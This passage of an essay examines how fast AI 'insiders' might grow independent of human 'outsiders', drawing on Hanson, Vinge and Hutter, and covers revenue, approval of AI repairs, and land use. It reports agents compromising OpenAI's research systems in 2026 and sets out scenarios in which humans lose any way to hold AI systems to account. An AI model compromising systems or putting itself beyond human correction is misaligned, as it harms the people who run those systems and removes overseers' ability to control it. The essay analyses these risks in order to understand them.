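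The process also depends on outsiders for money. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This revenue helps pay for more computers, so the companies need customers who find their products useful, and most of those customers live and work at human speed. A company that stopped releasing its best models could lose some of this income, unless it used the models to earn money in other ways.

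### What outsiders learn by being needed

People can be essential to a process without understanding it. During the Second World War, thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operated machines that separated uranium for the first atomic bombs. They watched dials and adjusted controls, and most learned what the work was for only after the bombing of Hiroshima. The project depended on them, but its leaders kept them ignorant of its purpose by telling each worker only what the job required.

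Outsiders who ran laboratories for fast insiders might be in a similar position, even if nobody wanted to deceive them. In the example above, they would receive a request every ten days and send back a result. They would know what they had tested, but an order for a chemical does not include the reasons for wanting it, and those reasons could rest on thousands of subjective years of thought. The insiders' need for laboratory work would keep the two groups in contact, but whether the outsiders could understand what they received would still depend on the questions that divide Hanson and Vinge.

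Outsiders who were asked for help could ask why it was needed, and refuse until they got an answer they could use. Anthropic gives a modest example from 2026, in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a fault in a software pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer could examine the repair before agreeing. If such requests came too fast, or the repairs became too complicated, people might approve them without understanding them. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, thought the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

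A refusal may also achieve less than outsiders expect. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure and restored it with tighter controls. In August, it restricted its Astra model further because of the model's possible abilities in cyberattacks. Over the following week, computing for models of that class fell by a further 59%. People clearly still controlled the machines and had slowed one line of work, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing.

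### When insiders no longer need outsiders

Hutter expected insiders to displace outsiders in an outward explosion, which turns ever more matter into computers. Hanson's reply in *Hutter on Singularity* again draws on history. Farmers wanted land, and quickly displaced foragers wherever crops or herds could live. Industry has needed much less land, and farming has continued alongside it for many of industry's doublings. Hanson expected that farms and factories could continue for a great many doublings of a newer growth mode if land was not central to it.

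But if the new economy doubled every month, even fifty doublings would take only about four years. Hanson's condition about land is also demanding. If the insiders' computers and power stations covered a millionth of the Earth's land and their area doubled along with the economy, they would cover all of it after twenty doublings. The insiders would have to get far more from each square metre or expand somewhere else.

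Readers of Hanson's post argued over the same point. One calculated that if the number of AIs doubled every year, there would be about 100,000 per human fifty years after the first AI. This reader expected them to want the Earth's surface for power and cooling. Another replied that solar panels can stand on cheaper land that is too poor for wheat. This answer holds as long as there is enough poor land.

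Outsiders who kept their land might still lose contact with the insiders. Industrial cities kept trading with farmers because city people needed food. Software minds would not need food, so they might leave farms alone simply because they had no use for them. Vinge thought superhumans and humans might coexist because they wanted different places to live, and suggested that superhumans might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He also mentioned a scenario of Moravec's in which old-style humans keep the Earth while competition is fierce everywhere else. Those humans would be safe while the arrangement lasted, but they would have no way to make the insiders answer them, because they would have nothing the insiders needed.
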